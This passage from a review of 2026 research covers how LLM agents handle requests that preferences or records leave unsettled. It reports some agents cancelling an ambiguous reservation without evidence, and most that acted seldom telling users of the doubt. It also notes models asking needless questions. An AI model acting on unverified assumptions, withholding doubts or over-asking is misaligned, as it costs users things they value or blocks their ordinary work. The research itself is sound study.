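These methods change how an agent learns. Several studies from 2026 instead test whether trained language models detect when a person's preferences don't settle what to do. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in which the agent lists every preference that fits what it has been told. If one action is acceptable under all of them, the agent acts. If each preference allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it asks. If no action meets the person's requirements, it proposes the smallest change to them.

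In the travel example, the agent shouldn't buy a ticket without asking, because no ticket is everyone's first choice. If it has to give up a ticket, it can release the evening flight without asking, since none of the three travellers would be worse off, but every other ticket is somebody's favourite. For a single loss, the rule therefore protects the same options as the reasonable-person rule of 1998. It also means that if one client in a hundred is afraid of flying, the agent has to question the other 99 too.

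Li and colleagues tested the rule on 4,320 invented problems, such as choosing a flat for a group or scheduling a meeting. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between acting, asking and changing the requirements 93% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it should have acted, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Spelling out the required form of the answer and asking for supporting evidence raised Astra's accuracy on half of the problems from 93% to 98%, so some of the difficulty came from the wording of the prompt.

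What happened in Yue's inbox was the opposite of asking needless questions. But the test problems stated most of the preferences, and the ones about missing preferences left out only one comparison, so there were only two possible orderings. A real principal doesn't provide such a list, so the agent or its designers must decide which preferences to consider. With a wide enough list, the agent would ask about nearly everything.

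Other models have asked too little. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four somewhat older models on questions that the stated preferences did not settle. The models did far worse on these than on questions with a definite answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised that these had no definite answer.

The models often made assumptions in place of missing information. When they were given only a ranking of single items and asked to compare two bundles, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if the other contained 20 items. An agent that applied this assumption to an inbox would save one highly valued message and give up 20 that were valued slightly less. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when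 the information was sufficient. The prompts, along with the newer models, may therefore explain some of the contrast with Li's results.

### When the agent can't see the difference

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about requests that rest on an unstated assumption. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two reservations under that name. By the paper's standard, the agent may cancel one only if it has evidence that the assumption holds, the user has settled the matter, or it tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo the cancellation.

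Overall, 36 earlier agents acted in 80% of runs when there was only one matching record, 54% when the search displayed one record but reported a total of two, and 20% when it displayed both. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted in the last two cases. They acted in at least 93% of runs when the search returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another.

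Being able to undo an action protected users less than it might seem. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted when the search reported a second record, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that no improvement in the model can remove. If an agent can read exactly the same information in two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. The argument applies to private tastes as well as hidden records. Suppose two principals give the same instruction and have identical inboxes, but one treasures a letter that the other has forgotten. Until the agent asks, it is equally likely to delete either person's letter. Its designers can have it ask both principals or neither, and they can use data on other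 people only to learn how often the answer would make a difference.
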